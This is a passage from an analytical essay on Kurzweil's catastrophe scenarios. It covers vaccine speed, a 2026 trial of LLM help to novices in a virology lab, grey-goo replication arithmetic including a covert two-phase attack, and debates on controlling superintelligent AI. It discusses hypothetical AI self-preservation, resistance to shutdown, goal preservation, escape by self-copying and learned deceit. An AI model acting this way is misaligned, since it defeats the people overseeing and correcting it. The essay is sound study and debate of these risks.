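| Regulators authorise emergency use | December 18 | 342 |

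The design took two days out of 342. If AI had produced the design instantly, the vaccine would have been ready two days earlier, on December 16. Trials and review took up most of the 277 days after the first dose, while the company built up production. Most people then had to wait longer, as Time described the Moderna and Pfizer-BioNTech vaccines as "being slowly rolled out" in the United States and Europe. The vaccines could change the course of the pandemic only once enough people had received them.

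AI may not even be the main reason the process took only two days. The National Academies' *Protecting Human Health Through Biotechnology Breakthroughs and Platforms* (2021) attributes the speed to a decade of work on Moderna's vaccine platform and a partnership with NIH scientists. An mRNA vaccine gives the body's cells instructions for making a piece of the virus, which the immune system learns to recognise. To target a new virus, the company can change the instructions and keep most of the rest of the vaccine. Scientists had also studied related coronaviruses for years, so they knew which piece to choose. They might not know this for an engineered virus of an unfamiliar kind.

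Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, Kurzweil recognised that trials were the slow part of developing treatments. In *AI-powered bio-tech can help deploy a vaccine in record time*, Kurzweil (2020) proposed testing treatments on tens of thousands of simulated patients, which would take hours or days. He expected that by the end of the decade scientists would be able to model all of biology and do without human trials. He had good reason to want a cure in weeks. He warned that the next pandemic might be a terrorist weapon, and that it might spread faster than COVID-19 and be 10 or 20 times as lethal. With the same number of cases, that would mean 70 to 140 million deaths.

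Kurzweil's own examples show that simulation was still far from replacing trials. Argonne National Laboratory used five supercomputers to narrow a billion molecules down to about 30 that might work against COVID-19, but researchers still had to study those 30 in a laboratory. In the 2024 book, he reports that only 13.8 percent of candidate drugs get through American trials to approval. Researchers had reasons to expect the other 86 percent to succeed, but those drugs were not safe and effective enough, or the researchers could not show that they were. A simulator would have to predict such failures before regulators could trust it to replace a trial.

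By June 2024 Kurzweil was promising less. In *A.I. can radically lengthen your lifespan, says futurist Ray Kurzweil. Here’s how* (2024), he expected that by the end of the 2020s simulators would generate "some key safety and efficacy data" within hours. This is more plausible, and such data could shorten trials without replacing them. *The Singularity Is Nearer by Ray Kurzweil*, a review of the 2024 book, accepts that simulated trials will be technically feasible but objects that Kurzweil never explains how companies would persuade governments to allow them.

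Vaccine trials also have a delay that faster computers don't remove, because researchers usually have to wait until enough unvaccinated volunteers have caught the disease to show that the vaccine works. With the COVID-19 vaccines, scientists showed that they can now design a defence in days when they know the type of virus well, but not that they can make a population safe in weeks, as Kurzweil's worst case would require.

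### Whether AI helps a beginner make a virus

Kurzweil writes about AI mostly as a way to design cures, but an attacker could use it too. Foreign Affairs' *The New Bioweapons* (2024) argues that advances in biotechnology, with help from AI, have made dangerous pathogens easier to create than ever. Large language models do better than experts on some written tests of virology and laboratory methods. If they could also teach beginners to do the lab work, the number of people able to make a dangerous virus could grow quickly.

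Hong, Kleinman and colleagues tested this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had little or no laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters that block dangerous biological requests switched off. The other 76 had the internet without AI.

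The participants worked alone in a real laboratory in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Their five tasks together resembled building a virus from its genetic sequence, though the virus they made was a harmless one that scientists use to carry genes into cells. The researchers gave them goals but no instructions, and the participants had to choose the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

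The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

| Result | AI and internet | Internet only | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 0.759 |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% | 0.059 |
| Completed the cell-growing task, among people who attended nearly every session | 79.7% | 62.5% | 0.025 |

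The P value is the probability of seeing a result at least this favourable to AI if AI made no difference. The AI group did slightly worse on the main measure, but the difference is far too small to be meaningful. They did better at growing cells, and finished that task about six days sooner on average. They also got further through the procedures, with a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

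After the trial, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a statistical model to use more of the data. They estimated that AI makes success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent range from 0.74 to 2.62. For the three core tasks together, the estimate was 1.32, with a range from 0.69 to 2.35. With the internet alone, 6.6 percent of people succeeded at these tasks, so the estimate implies a success rate of about 9 percent with AI, with a range from 4.5 to 15.5 percent. AI probably helped a little, but the results are also consistent with it slightly lowering people's chances or doubling them.

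So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed an important effect. The researchers calculate that it had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks. Experts and experienced forecasters had expected 12 percent of the internet group and 27 percent of the AI group to succeed. Both predictions were much too high, which suggests that people who judge the danger from written tests underestimate how hard laboratory work is.

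Records of the participants' activity help explain the result. The models gave useful step-by-step advice on growing cells, but often produced wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials for assembling DNA. Beginners had trouble spotting these mistakes. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because hand movements are easier to copy from a video than from a written description. People who used AI more did not do better at growing cells.

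AI developers had already taken precautions. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections against biological misuse because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help someone with a basic technical education make a biological weapon. That August, OpenAI treated GPT-5 as "High" capability in biology, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. Participants in the trial used both models, but GPT-5 was available only for the last two weeks.

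The trial doesn't show that these decisions were wrong. Both companies acted because they could not rule out a serious risk, and the trial doesn't rule it out either, since its result is compatible with a doubling of success. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes both companies, helped fund the trial, but the researchers registered their main measure in advance and the funders had no authority over the design.

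The models in the trial were more than a year old by October 2026, and no laboratory trial of their successors appears to have been published. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. Newer systems make fewer of the sequence errors that held participants back, and people are getting better at using them. The trial also left out trained biologists, who can recognise a bad answer and rephrase the question. They are closer to the skilled attacker Kurzweil described in 2005, and AI might help them more than it helped the participants.

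The trial also made the work easier by providing a laboratory and materials, and by having participants practise separate tasks rather than complete a whole project. A real attacker would have to obtain everything without attracting attention. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist who campaigns for better protection against engineered pandemics, wants to make that harder by having all orders for synthetic DNA screened, according to 80,000 Hours's introduction to an interview with him. Screening would work against both beginners and experts, with or without help from AI, as long as they had to buy their DNA. The review that criticised Kurzweil on regulation also faults his 2024 book for omitting Esvelt's warnings.

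## Self-replicating nanomachines

Kurzweil also fears a machine that could take apart almost any living thing and use the material to build copies of itself. A virus, by contrast, can copy itself only inside the cells of species it has adapted to. The physicist Freeman Dyson discussed self-reproducing machines in a 1972 lecture, and *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) names him as perhaps one of the first scientists to raise concerns about their safety.

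Eric Drexler made the danger famous in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. The book describes assemblers, machines that would build objects, including more assemblers, molecule by molecule. Drexler warned that if such machines could survive outdoors, artificial "bacteria" might spread like pollen and reduce the living world to dust within days. He thought a simple laboratory accident might be enough to start this. People who followed nanotechnology called it the grey goo problem, although Drexler noted that the machines need not be grey or gooey. He took the name to mean that something could outcompete all life and still be less interesting than a weed.

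### Kurzweil's calculation

Kurzweil thought people would have a good reason to build nanobots that copy themselves, because nanobots would be useful only in the trillions. Copying would produce that many quickly, since forty doublings turn one machine into a trillion. The danger is that the mechanism that stops the copying might fail.

In 2005 he estimated how long runaway nanobots would take to consume all living matter. He divided the number of carbon atoms in living things by the number in one nanobot, which gives the number of copies, and then worked out how many doublings it takes to reach that number:

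$$\log_2\left(\frac{10^{45}}{10^{6}}\right) = \log_2 10^{39} \approx 130$$

At 100 seconds per doubling, this takes about three and a half hours. The table shows the same calculation with a modern estimate of 550 billion tonnes of carbon in living matter.

| Step | Kurzweil's figures | With the modern carbon estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon atoms in living matter | $10^{45}$ | $2.8 \times 10^{40}$ |
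| Carbon atoms in one nanobot | $10^{6}$ | $10^{6}$ |
| Copies needed | $10^{39}$ | $2.8 \times 10^{34}$ |
| Doublings | about 130 | about 114 |
| Time at 100 seconds each | 3 hours 36 minutes | 3 hours 11 minutes |

Kurzweil's figure for the carbon in Earth's biomass is about 36,000 times too high, but correcting it shortens his estimate of how long self-replicating nanobots would take to consume that biomass by only 25 minutes. He said the result depends only on rough orders of magnitude.

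He also recognised that nanobots starting in one place would soon run out of nearby food. They are too small to travel fast, so he expected the destruction to take weeks to circle the globe. People might notice it and respond in that time.

An attacker could avoid this delay by spreading the nanobots first. In Kurzweil's two-phase version, they spread quietly for several weeks and use only one carbon atom in every thousand trillion ($10^{15}$). Then they all start copying themselves where they are. Increasing their number a thousand trillion times takes about 50 doublings, or roughly ninety minutes by his estimate. Almost nothing would be visible for most of that time, because ten doublings before the end the nanobots would have consumed only about a thousandth of the living matter around them.

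The corrected carbon figure makes this version more worrying. At one part in a thousand trillion of 550 billion tonnes, the hidden nanobots would weigh only about half a kilogram in total, but there would be around 54,000 of them for every square metre of the Earth's surface.

The copying time of 100 seconds comes from *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, by Robert Freitas (2000), then a research scientist at the nanotechnology company Zyvex. (Ecophagy means eating the environment.) Freitas's figure is for a machine of at least 70 million atoms. Kurzweil's nanobot has a million carbon atoms, fewer than the 4 million atoms in a single robotic arm of the design Freitas used, so it is probably too small to work. This error hardly matters either, since a machine of Freitas's size would need about 109 doublings, or three hours.

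Because the calculation is so robust, it gives an alarming answer for almost anything that can copy itself. By the same arithmetic, the descendants of a bacterium that has ten billion carbon atoms and divides every twenty minutes would consume all living matter in about 34 hours. Bacteria have had billions of years to do this and haven't, partly because they run out of food they can digest. The calculation shows how fast copying would go if nothing limited it, but not whether anyone can build the machine, or whether the machine could find energy and raw materials and get rid of its heat.

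### What would slow the machines down

Freitas examined these limits in detail. Travel is the easiest for an attacker to overcome. Machines drifting on the wind at 10 metres per second would take about a month to cover the planet from one starting point, but only about six hours from 10,000 evenly spaced points and 40 minutes from a million.

Raw materials could be a bigger obstacle. The designs Freitas looked at are between 3.7 and 8 percent sulphur by weight, while the human body is only about 0.2 percent sulphur. Collecting enough sulphur could make copying up to 41 times slower, stretching three hours to about five days. Designers might avoid the problem by using less sulphur, as Freitas thinks they could with some other scarce elements.

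Heat is the most serious limit, because building things from molecules releases energy. Freitas assumes about 100 megajoules for each kilogram of machine. He calculates that releasing the chemical energy of all living matter at once could heat the machines and their remaining food by about 5,000 °C, burning the food before the machines could use it. If they copied themselves slowly enough to warm the Earth by only about 4 °C, the final doubling would take around 20 months, which Freitas considers plenty of time to detect them and respond.

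Twenty months is probably too long. The calculation applies the 100 megajoules per kilogram to the whole mass of living matter, although Freitas expects less than a quarter of that mass to end up in the machines. The total is about five times the chemical energy he says living matter contains. If the machines released only that energy, they could finish in about four months. The heat limit also depends on the machines being inefficient. Drexler has calculated that molecular manufacturing might in theory release only 0.1 megajoules per kilogram, and the final doubling could then take less than twenty minutes without boiling water. Freitas knew of no design that efficient.

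Freitas's conclusion that every scenario seems to allow early detection is hard to reconcile with one of his own examples, "grey dust", airborne machines that would run on sunlight and take their carbon from the air. Starting from a single machine, they could block out the sun in two days. Instruments that measure sunlight would detect the dust at about 1 percent of full coverage, only three and a half hours before the sky went dark. More sensitive dust monitors might give an earlier warning, but somebody would have to develop and install them first.

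An attacker might also want to destroy living things without turning all of them into machines. Freitas imagines nanobots that multiply quietly, then stop copying themselves and cut through tissue. He estimates that about 40 grams of them inside a human body could kill a person in one second. If a monitoring system caught them at one milligram, they would need about 60 years to do the same damage, so early detection is crucial. Freitas wanted research on detection to begin long before anyone could build the machines. He also called for an immediate international moratorium on building artificial life out of non-biological hardware, but would have allowed computer simulations to continue.

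Freitas disagreed with Drexler's early view that grey goo might begin with a simple accident. Like Kurzweil, he thought people were very unlikely to build a grey goo machine by mistake, because it would have to be able to consume every kind of living matter.

### Safeguards against runaway copying

The Foresight Institute, which Drexler founded with Christine Peterson, drew up guidelines for nanotechnologists. The most important is that nobody should build a machine that can copy itself in a natural, uncontrolled environment. The institute's *Fine-grained relinquishment of nanotechnology* reports that Kurzweil supports this rule. He uses it as one of his main examples of giving up a narrow line of work without giving up a whole field.

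Other Foresight proposals would make it harder for an escaped machine to copy itself. A designer could make the machine depend on an ingredient that doesn't occur in nature, so that it would run out of it outside the factory. The factory could also make products that can't copy themselves.

Ralph Merkle, a nanotechnologist, proposed a further safeguard called the broadcast architecture. Unlike a living cell, which carries complete instructions for making another cell, a machine with this design would have to get its instructions from a secure central server, which could stop the copying by withholding them. Kurzweil saw this as one way nanotechnology could be safer than biology, since nobody can cut a natural bacterium off from its own DNA.

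He didn't think it would stop a determined attacker, who could alter the machine to keep the instructions and pass them on to its copies. Designers could give the machine too little memory to hold the full set, but the attacker could add more. Designers could also encrypt the instructions, but he pointed out how easily people had defeated the copy protection on music files. These safeguards would therefore prevent accidents much better than attacks, and by Freitas's reasoning accidents are the less likely cause.

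Kurzweil's main answer to an attack is a nanotechnology immune system. Nanobot sentinels throughout the environment would look for dangerous replicators, and defensive nanobots would destroy them. Freitas gives a condition for a stock of defenders to stop the attackers from increasing:

$$M_{\text{defenders}} \geq \frac{t_{\text{destroy}}}{t_{\text{copy}}} \times M_{\text{attackers}}$$

Here $M$ is the total mass of each side, $t_{\text{destroy}}$ is the time a defender takes to find and disable one attacker, and $t_{\text{copy}}$ is the time an attacker takes to copy itself. If $t_{\text{destroy}}$ is 10 seconds and $t_{\text{copy}}$ is 100 seconds, the defenders need to weigh only a tenth as much as the attackers. But if the attackers outgrow a fixed stock of defenders, having twice as many defenders would have delayed that by only 100 seconds.

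This is why Kurzweil thinks the defenders will eventually have to copy themselves too. Freitas would rather build factories in advance to make defenders that cannot copy themselves. Kurzweil agrees that this should be enough at first, but not once strong AI has made nanomachines more varied and complex. He therefore wants the Foresight rule to exempt the immune system, as well as probes that would copy themselves while exploring other planetary systems.

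Freitas estimates that the monitoring alone would take $10^{21}$ nanobots, enough to inspect every cell on Earth except bacteria about once a year. They would fill only about 1,000 cubic metres and use 10 gigawatts of power, but they would have to enter the cells of every person.

Bill Joy objected that such a system might attack the world it was supposed to protect, much as a person's immune system can attack the body. Kurzweil replied that people are still better off with an immune system than without one. But the immune system defends against germs that already exist. If everyone followed the Foresight rule, there would be no rogue replicators to defend against, and building self-copying defenders would create what the rule was meant to prevent. Kurzweil's exception makes sense only if someone is likely to break the rule, and even then the defenders would have to be harder to misuse than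 the machines they fight. Freitas and Merkle agree with Kurzweil that a ban on research would fail, and they think defences are feasible but would take significant effort.

### Doubts about whether anyone could build them

Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, argued that assemblers were impossible. In 2001 he calculated that one nanobot placing a billion atoms a second would take 19 million years to make about 30 grams of material, so any practical scheme would need vast numbers of them. He thought even one could not work. To control a chemical reaction, an assembler would have to hold many atoms at once in a tiny space, and its "fingers", themselves made of atoms, would be too fat to fit. They would also be too sticky, because an atom that bonded to a finger might not come off.

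Drexler replied that assemblers would not need such fingers. They could hold a reactive molecule and press it against the right place, where it would react through ordinary chemistry. Cells already build complicated molecules with ribosomes, which join amino acids into proteins in the order that genetic instructions specify. In their published debate in 2003, Smalley answered that ribosomes work in water, which limits what they can make. Drexler said his machines would not work like ribosomes or need water.

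Drexler's designs don't use the kind of fingers Smalley described, so Smalley's objection doesn't prove that assemblers are impossible. The ribosome doesn't prove that Drexler's designs would work, though, because he proposed much harder materials and a different kind of chemistry. In 1999 two researchers used the tip of a scanning microscope to bond a single molecule to a single atom. This showed that people can direct a reaction by position, but an assembler would have to do it about a million times a second with almost no mistakes.

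The physicist Richard Jones accepts that nanomachines are possible, because cells are full of them, but he doubts that tiny diamond gears and shafts are a good way to build them. At that scale, heat constantly shakes every part, and surfaces stick together strongly. Cells use soft, flexible molecules that take advantage of this motion. Drexler and his colleagues had calculated in 2001 that the jostling of water would move a nanobot a thousandth of a millimetre wide by less than its own width in a second. That calculation answers a worry about steering the nanobot, but not Jones's concern about the moving parts inside it.

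Jones's argument could weaken Kurzweil's case for ranking nanobots as more dangerous than pathogens. If working nanomachines have to be soft and wet like cells, they may lack much of the strength and speed Kurzweil expects, and would have to compete with bacteria that have been evolving for billions of years.

### Doubts about whether anyone would need them

In 2004 Drexler himself argued that manufacturing did not require free-living replicators, in a paper called *Safe Exponential Manufacturing*, written with Chris Phoenix of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology. According to the abstract, which Boing Boing (2004) reprinted, manufacturing systems would not need to move about, use natural resources or gradually mutate. Small machines fixed inside a factory could make parts, and larger machines could assemble them.

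Such a factory could still make another factory. The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology's *Safe Utilization of Nanotechnology* describes one that would fit on a table and duplicate itself in an hour. But people would have to supply it with power and prepared materials, and they could switch it off. The same document calls grey goo unlikely but possible.

Drexler (2004), in *You have been 'grey gooed'*, wrote that machines that do not copy themselves would be simpler and more efficient. This greatly weakens the case for worrying about an accident, because a company that wanted to make things cheaply would have no reason to build machines that could survive outdoors and consume whatever they found. Drexler also complained that talk of grey goo had made rational public debate harder and drawn attention away from issues such as strategic competition.

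Kurzweil accepted that factories could be safe, but he thought people would build replicators for other purposes, including weapons and the nanotechnological immune system he himself proposed. He and Drexler therefore disagree mostly about people's motives for building them. Someone who wanted to kill everyone might build a replicator even if it was a poor way to make anything. An army would have reason to hesitate because, like a contagious virus, a replicator could spread to its own side.

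### Molecular manufacturing in 2026

Nobody appears to have built a general-purpose molecular assembler, let alone one that can copy itself from raw materials. In 2000 Kurzweil estimated that self-replicating nanomachines were at least one decade away and probably more than two, and 26 years later there is no sign that they are close.

Researchers have made progress on some of the parts. They can place single phosphorus atoms in silicon to make experimental quantum computers, but this takes a carefully prepared surface and a vacuum. They can also design new proteins and fold DNA into simple machines. In 2023 a team including researchers at New York University reported DNA robots that copied themselves. The team had to supply ready-made pieces of DNA and control the temperature and ultraviolet light, so the robots could not have done this outside the laboratory.

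An artificial replicator might come from biology first. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* against creating mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in natural life. Such bacteria might evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants, as well as the predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check. The scientists thought making them would take at least a decade. Mirror bacteria would use the same kind of chemistry as ordinary cells, so Smalley's objections to assemblers would not apply to them.

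## Losing control of artificial intelligence

Most of the safeguards against runaway nanobots, such as the broadcast architecture, work only because the nanobots are too stupid to evade them. Kurzweil pointed out in 2005 that strong AI would find a way round them. He concluded that intelligence is "inherently impossible to control".

He has argued ever since that AI will probably turn out well anyway. His reasons have changed much less than AI has, and several incidents in 2026 tested one of them.

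### The remedy of 2005

When Kurzweil wrote *The Singularity Is Near*, Eliezer Yudkowsky was one of the few people working full time on the problem. He had co-founded a small research institute in California and wanted to design what he called friendly AI, which would stay well disposed towards people even after it had rewritten its own design. He argued that nobody could recall a self-improving AI, so its designers would have to "get it right the first time", with "zero nonrecoverable errors". Engineers can usually fix a mistake and try again, but they could not if the AI had copied itself elsewhere before they noticed the mistake.

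Kurzweil thought this work was useful for discussion, but that nobody could yet guarantee an AI would share human ethics. He proposed keeping an open free market, in which many groups improve AI in small steps and customers accept or reject each one. He thought AI developed this way would come to reflect widely held values, whereas secret government programmes would drive other developers underground and dangerous uses would probably come to dominate.

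Kurzweil reports Yudkowsky's warning that people could not undo some mistakes with AI, then recommends the free market in the next paragraph without explaining how the two are compatible. Markets correct mistakes by trial and error. Drivers find out that a car is unsafe because some of the cars crash. If Yudkowsky was right, customers would find out about such mistakes with AI too late.

He could answer that AI would improve in small steps, so a badly designed system would cause minor trouble before it could do anything irreversible. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, has made a similar argument and once estimated the chance of things going well by default at about 90 percent. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) reply in *AI Risk Skepticism* that nobody knows how fast AI will improve or how it will fail, and that waiting for problems to appear can keep people safe only for a limited time.

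Shah's argument can work if minor failures are far more common than irreversible ones. Suppose an AI does something mildly harmful in one task out of a thousand and something irreversible in one out of a billion. After a million tasks, there will have been about a thousand minor failures, but only about a 0.1 percent chance of an irreversible one. The minor failures give plenty of warning, but this helps only if people notice them, if the same fault would cause the irreversible failure, and if developers fix that fault rather than just hide its symptoms.

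Kurzweil also hoped that AI would learn liberty, tolerance and respect for knowledge from the society around it. He admitted in the same chapter that people don't agree on what their values should be. For the more distant future, when he expects most intelligence to be nonbiological, he said only that he hoped human values would "remain influential".

### From one Asilomar to another

By late 2014, the physicist Stephen Hawking and the entrepreneur Elon Musk had warned that AI could threaten humanity. Kurzweil answered them in TIME on December 19, in the same essay that praised the biologists' guidelines from Asilomar. He objected to films in which one or two groups fight for control of "the AI", because one or two billion people were already using AI on their phones. He expected human-level AI sooner than most researchers did, but he thought there was still time to agree on ethical standards.

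Kurzweil suggested defining the mission of each AI program and building in encrypted safeguards against unauthorised use. That might stop a thief from using someone else's AI, but it would do much less if the AI itself were the problem, for the reason he had given in 2005.

In 2017 he went to Asilomar for a conference on AI inspired by the one in 1975. It produced 23 principles, and in 2024 Kurzweil singled out four of them for praise:

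- If an AI system causes harm, people should be able to find out why.
- An AI system that takes part in a court's decision should give an explanation that a competent person can check.
- Countries should avoid an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons.
- Developers should build superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity, and in the service of widely shared ethical ideals.

Kurzweil didn't mention the principle that calls for strict safety and control measures on AI systems that improve or copy themselves, although it is the one closest to his own greatest fear. The principle about finding the cause of harm is mostly useful after the harm has happened, so it would help people avoid a second accident only if they survived the first.

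Kurzweil is also ambivalent about autonomous weapons. He praises the principle against an arms race, but earlier in the same essay he asks whether people would want their own side to observe a ban if hostile armies did not. He suggests they would want their machines to be more intelligent than the enemy's. If every government thinks this way, the result is the arms race the principle is meant to prevent.

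### Four arguments for cautious optimism

The 2024 essay contains Kurzweil's most complete case that people can keep AI safe. He doesn't set it out formally, but it amounts to four arguments.

| Argument | Premises | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Market acceptance | People will build artificial general intelligence to solve real problems, and the market can accept or reject each step towards superintelligence | Developers have strong incentives to make AI beneficial |
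| Shared values | AI is growing out of an economy that people and machines already run together | AI will reflect our values, because in an important sense it will be us |
| Better institutions | Progress in ethical ideals has already greatly reduced violence | The most important way to keep AI safe is to protect and improve government and social institutions |
| Wide distribution | AI makes people more capable whatever their values are | If many people share its powers, its effects will reflect the values of humanity as a whole |

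The arguments about institutions and distribution are mainly about misuse. Better laws can restrain a dictator or a criminal, and a balance of power can keep any one group from dominating the rest. Neither has an obvious effect on an AI that acts against everyone's wishes, including its owner's. Kurzweil relies mostly on the market and shared values to guard against that danger.

His own concessions weaken the market argument. For example, he admits that people won't fully understand most of a superintelligent system's decisions. He illustrates this with a program that plays the board game Go far better than any human. Even if the program explained its strategy, the best player in the world might not entirely grasp it.

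An AI's skill at Go is relatively easy to judge, because anyone can see who won. If a superintelligent system recommended an economic policy, its customers might have to wait years for the results, and they might never know what a better system would have recommended. Customers can reject an AI when they see it fail, but they may miss failures like these and keep buying it.

Kurzweil also concedes the risk of a military race. Armies are customers too, and they accept a weapon because it works, so a manufacturer can satisfy its customers with a product that does harm. Kurzweil notes that a drone that delivers medicine to a hospital cut off by rain could later carry explosives to the same hospital.

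People who find talk of an AI takeover absurd may reject the market argument too. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* compares such a takeover to science fiction and argues that AI is much more likely to save humanity than to destroy it. But it warns against leaving unrestricted development to profit-driven companies trying to put each other out of business.

### Hibbard's question

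Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, raised a good objection to the argument from shared values within weeks of the 2005 book's publication. In his *Review of The Singularity is Near by Ray Kurzweil*, he liked the book and agreed that the technology promised enormous benefits. But he complained that Kurzweil had described defences against engineered pathogens and nanobots in detail and had given almost none against AI.

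Kurzweil argued that AI will reflect our values because it will be us. Hibbard replied, "But which of us?" He expected the rich and powerful to get AI first and then decide whether anyone else could have it. He also pointed out that "we" build and control nuclear weapons, so by Kurzweil's reasoning those weapons would also reflect our values and need no regulation.

Hibbard thought Kurzweil was inconsistent. Kurzweil wanted an open market for AI and opposed secretive government programmes, yet in the same autumn he and Bill Joy objected to the publication of the 1918 flu genome. Kurzweil and Joy wanted someone to decide who could have the genome, but Kurzweil wanted no such gatekeeper for AI, even though he considered it more dangerous. Hibbard overstated the case slightly when he took the objection to mean that Kurzweil preferred secretive government programmes for viruses.

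Kurzweil's best reply is that a genome is a single text that people can withhold, while AI is a huge field. In 2024 he wrote that it is very difficult to usefully restrict any fundamental AI capability, because the idea of general intelligence is so broad. This is a good reason to doubt that a ban would work, but regulators could still require tests of particular systems, as they do for drugs without restricting chemistry. Hibbard noticed that when Kurzweil answered his critics on regulation, he discussed only whether it would slow technology, not whether AI should be regulated.

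Kurzweil and Hibbard also disagreed about whether a technical solution was possible. Kurzweil had written that none could work against a greater intelligence. Hibbard answered that designers could make an AI that did not want to get round its safeguards, and that AI systems that complied with the rules could help find and stop those that did not. Kurzweil's own remedy is similar, since an AI that shared human values would not want to escape. But he expected the market and the surrounding culture to supply those values, while Hibbard wanted designers and regulators to build them in deliberately.

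Deliberately giving machines safe goals is difficult too. In 2001 Hibbard proposed training machines to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language, and then making human happiness the machines' basic motive. Yudkowsky objected that a superintelligence trained this way might fill the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of smiling faces. Hibbard replied that a superintelligence would recognise happiness better than people do, so pictures would not fool it.

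Hibbard was probably right that the machine could tell a picture from a happy person, but its training might still have given it the goal of producing smiles rather than happiness. Smiles and happiness would appear together in the training examples, so nobody would find out which one the machine was pursuing until it had the power to produce one without the other.

### Whether intelligence brings good values

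Kurzweil would have less to worry about if very intelligent systems tended to become kind. Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom see no good reason to expect this. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence could, in principle, be combined with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. His best-known example is a superintelligence whose only final goal is to make paperclips. It might understand human morality and still have no reason to act on it.

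Bostrom adds that certain intermediate goals would help with almost any final goal. An AI can make more paperclips, or prove more theorems, if it stays switched on, keeps its goal unchanged, becomes more intelligent, develops better technology and acquires more resources. It could therefore come into conflict with people who want to switch it off or need the same resources, even though its goal isn't to harm them.

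For this reason Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, concludes that careful accounts of the danger are about indifference, not malevolence. Kurzweil's use of words such as "unfriendly" and "pathological" obscures this because they suggest that something is wrong with the AI, whereas the paperclip maker would be working exactly as its goal required.

Jerry Kaplan, a sceptic who has worked on AI since the 1970s, told an interviewer that it is "complete and absolute nonsense" to fear that AI systems will come alive, realise that people are exploiting them and decide to wipe out humanity. He may well be right, but this does not answer Bostrom's argument, which does not require an AI to be conscious or resentful. Kaplan does take the nearer risks seriously. In *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan*, Lehmann (2026) reports that he compares chatbots to a dog that can bark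 but not bite, but considers AI agents another matter.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson objects more directly to the orthogonality thesis. He says that anyone who accepts it as a practical guide can't regard education and enlightenment as ways of making people morally better. He is partly right, because people often do become less cruel when they learn more about others. But nearly all of them could already feel sympathy before they were educated. An AI might have no sympathy, so learning the same facts might not make it less cruel.

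Today's language models provide some support for both sides. They learn from human writing, which includes a great deal of moral argument, and they can usually identify what most people would consider right. Yudkowsky's critics had no such systems to point to in 2005. But a model can identify what people value without valuing it, and models also learn about deceit from the same writing.

### Goertzel's case for benign AI

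Ben Goertzel is one of the most committed optimists about AI. He and Yudkowsky argued on the same mailing lists in the late 1990s and agreed that machines could become vastly more intelligent than people. Goertzel says Yudkowsky was less worried then because he believed he knew how to build a benevolent superintelligence.

In 2026 Goertzel debated the podcaster Liron Shapira in *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*. He called the orthogonality thesis "dishonest and misleading", but when Shapira pressed him he accepted that its weakest version, that at least one possible AI system is extremely intelligent and has repellent values, is probably true. He was less sure that such systems are common, and he didn't think it mattered, because nobody will pick an AI at random. He compared this to raising his five children. He doesn't worry about whether a random child would love him, because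 he raised his own in a particular way. Shapira agreed that the important question is which AI systems people will build.

Goertzel thinks people can build a benevolent AI. Its designers would make compassion one of its top goals, then raise it much as parents raise a child, by working with it on things that benefit others. He considers this no harder than other major engineering projects. He also says he has a mathematical argument that a compassionate AI with the right design would probably stay compassionate as it rewrote itself.

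The argument uses the idea of a fixed point, which is something that a process leaves unchanged. If $G$ stands for the AI's goals and $M$ for the process by which it modifies itself, a fixed point is a set of goals for which

$$M(G) = G$$

An AI could stay compassionate while changing its own code by simulating each change first and rejecting any that would make it less compassionate. A superintelligence might do this well. Goertzel concedes that an AI at about the human level could not predict the effects reliably enough, so his argument doesn't cover the first systems people build.

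Another problem is that bad goals might also be fixed points, because a selfish AI could run the same simulations and reject any change that would make it kinder. Bostrom expects this, since he lists keeping one's present goals among the intermediate goals that nearly every agent has. Goertzel has tried to convince himself that a nasty AI would become compassionate, but admits he hasn't "quite managed to yet". His optimism therefore depends on people getting the starting values right, which is close to Yudkowsky's position in 2005.

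They still disagree about how hard that is. Goertzel's experiments show some of the difficulty. His group has built agents that can rewrite their own code while they talk to a user. The agents sometimes misunderstand the user and do the wrong thing, and occasionally one disables itself with a bad modification. The group now has agents test each change on a clone first. Goertzel says these systems aren't intelligent enough to be dangerous.

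Goertzel is most afraid of the period between the first human-level AI and superintelligence, when governments and companies would use the new systems for their own ends. He thinks this period will be short. Like Kurzweil, he expects human-level AI around 2029, but he thinks it would become significantly superhuman within six months to a year, and go far beyond that in another year or two.

| | Kurzweil | Goertzel |
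|---|---|---|
| Human-level AI | 2029 | About 2029 |
| From there to vastly superhuman intelligence | 16 years | 1.5 to 3 years |
| Rounds of market feedback, with one new generation a year | 16 | 1 to 3 |

The difference matters a lot for Kurzweil's market argument. Sixteen generations would give customers and regulators many chances to find faults while AI was still fairly weak, but three at most would give them hardly any. If AI speeds up its own development as much as Goertzel expects, Kurzweil's small steps would turn into a few very large ones. This is a strange problem for Kurzweil, because here Goertzel expects progress to accelerate more than Kurzweil does.

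### The break-in at Hugging Face

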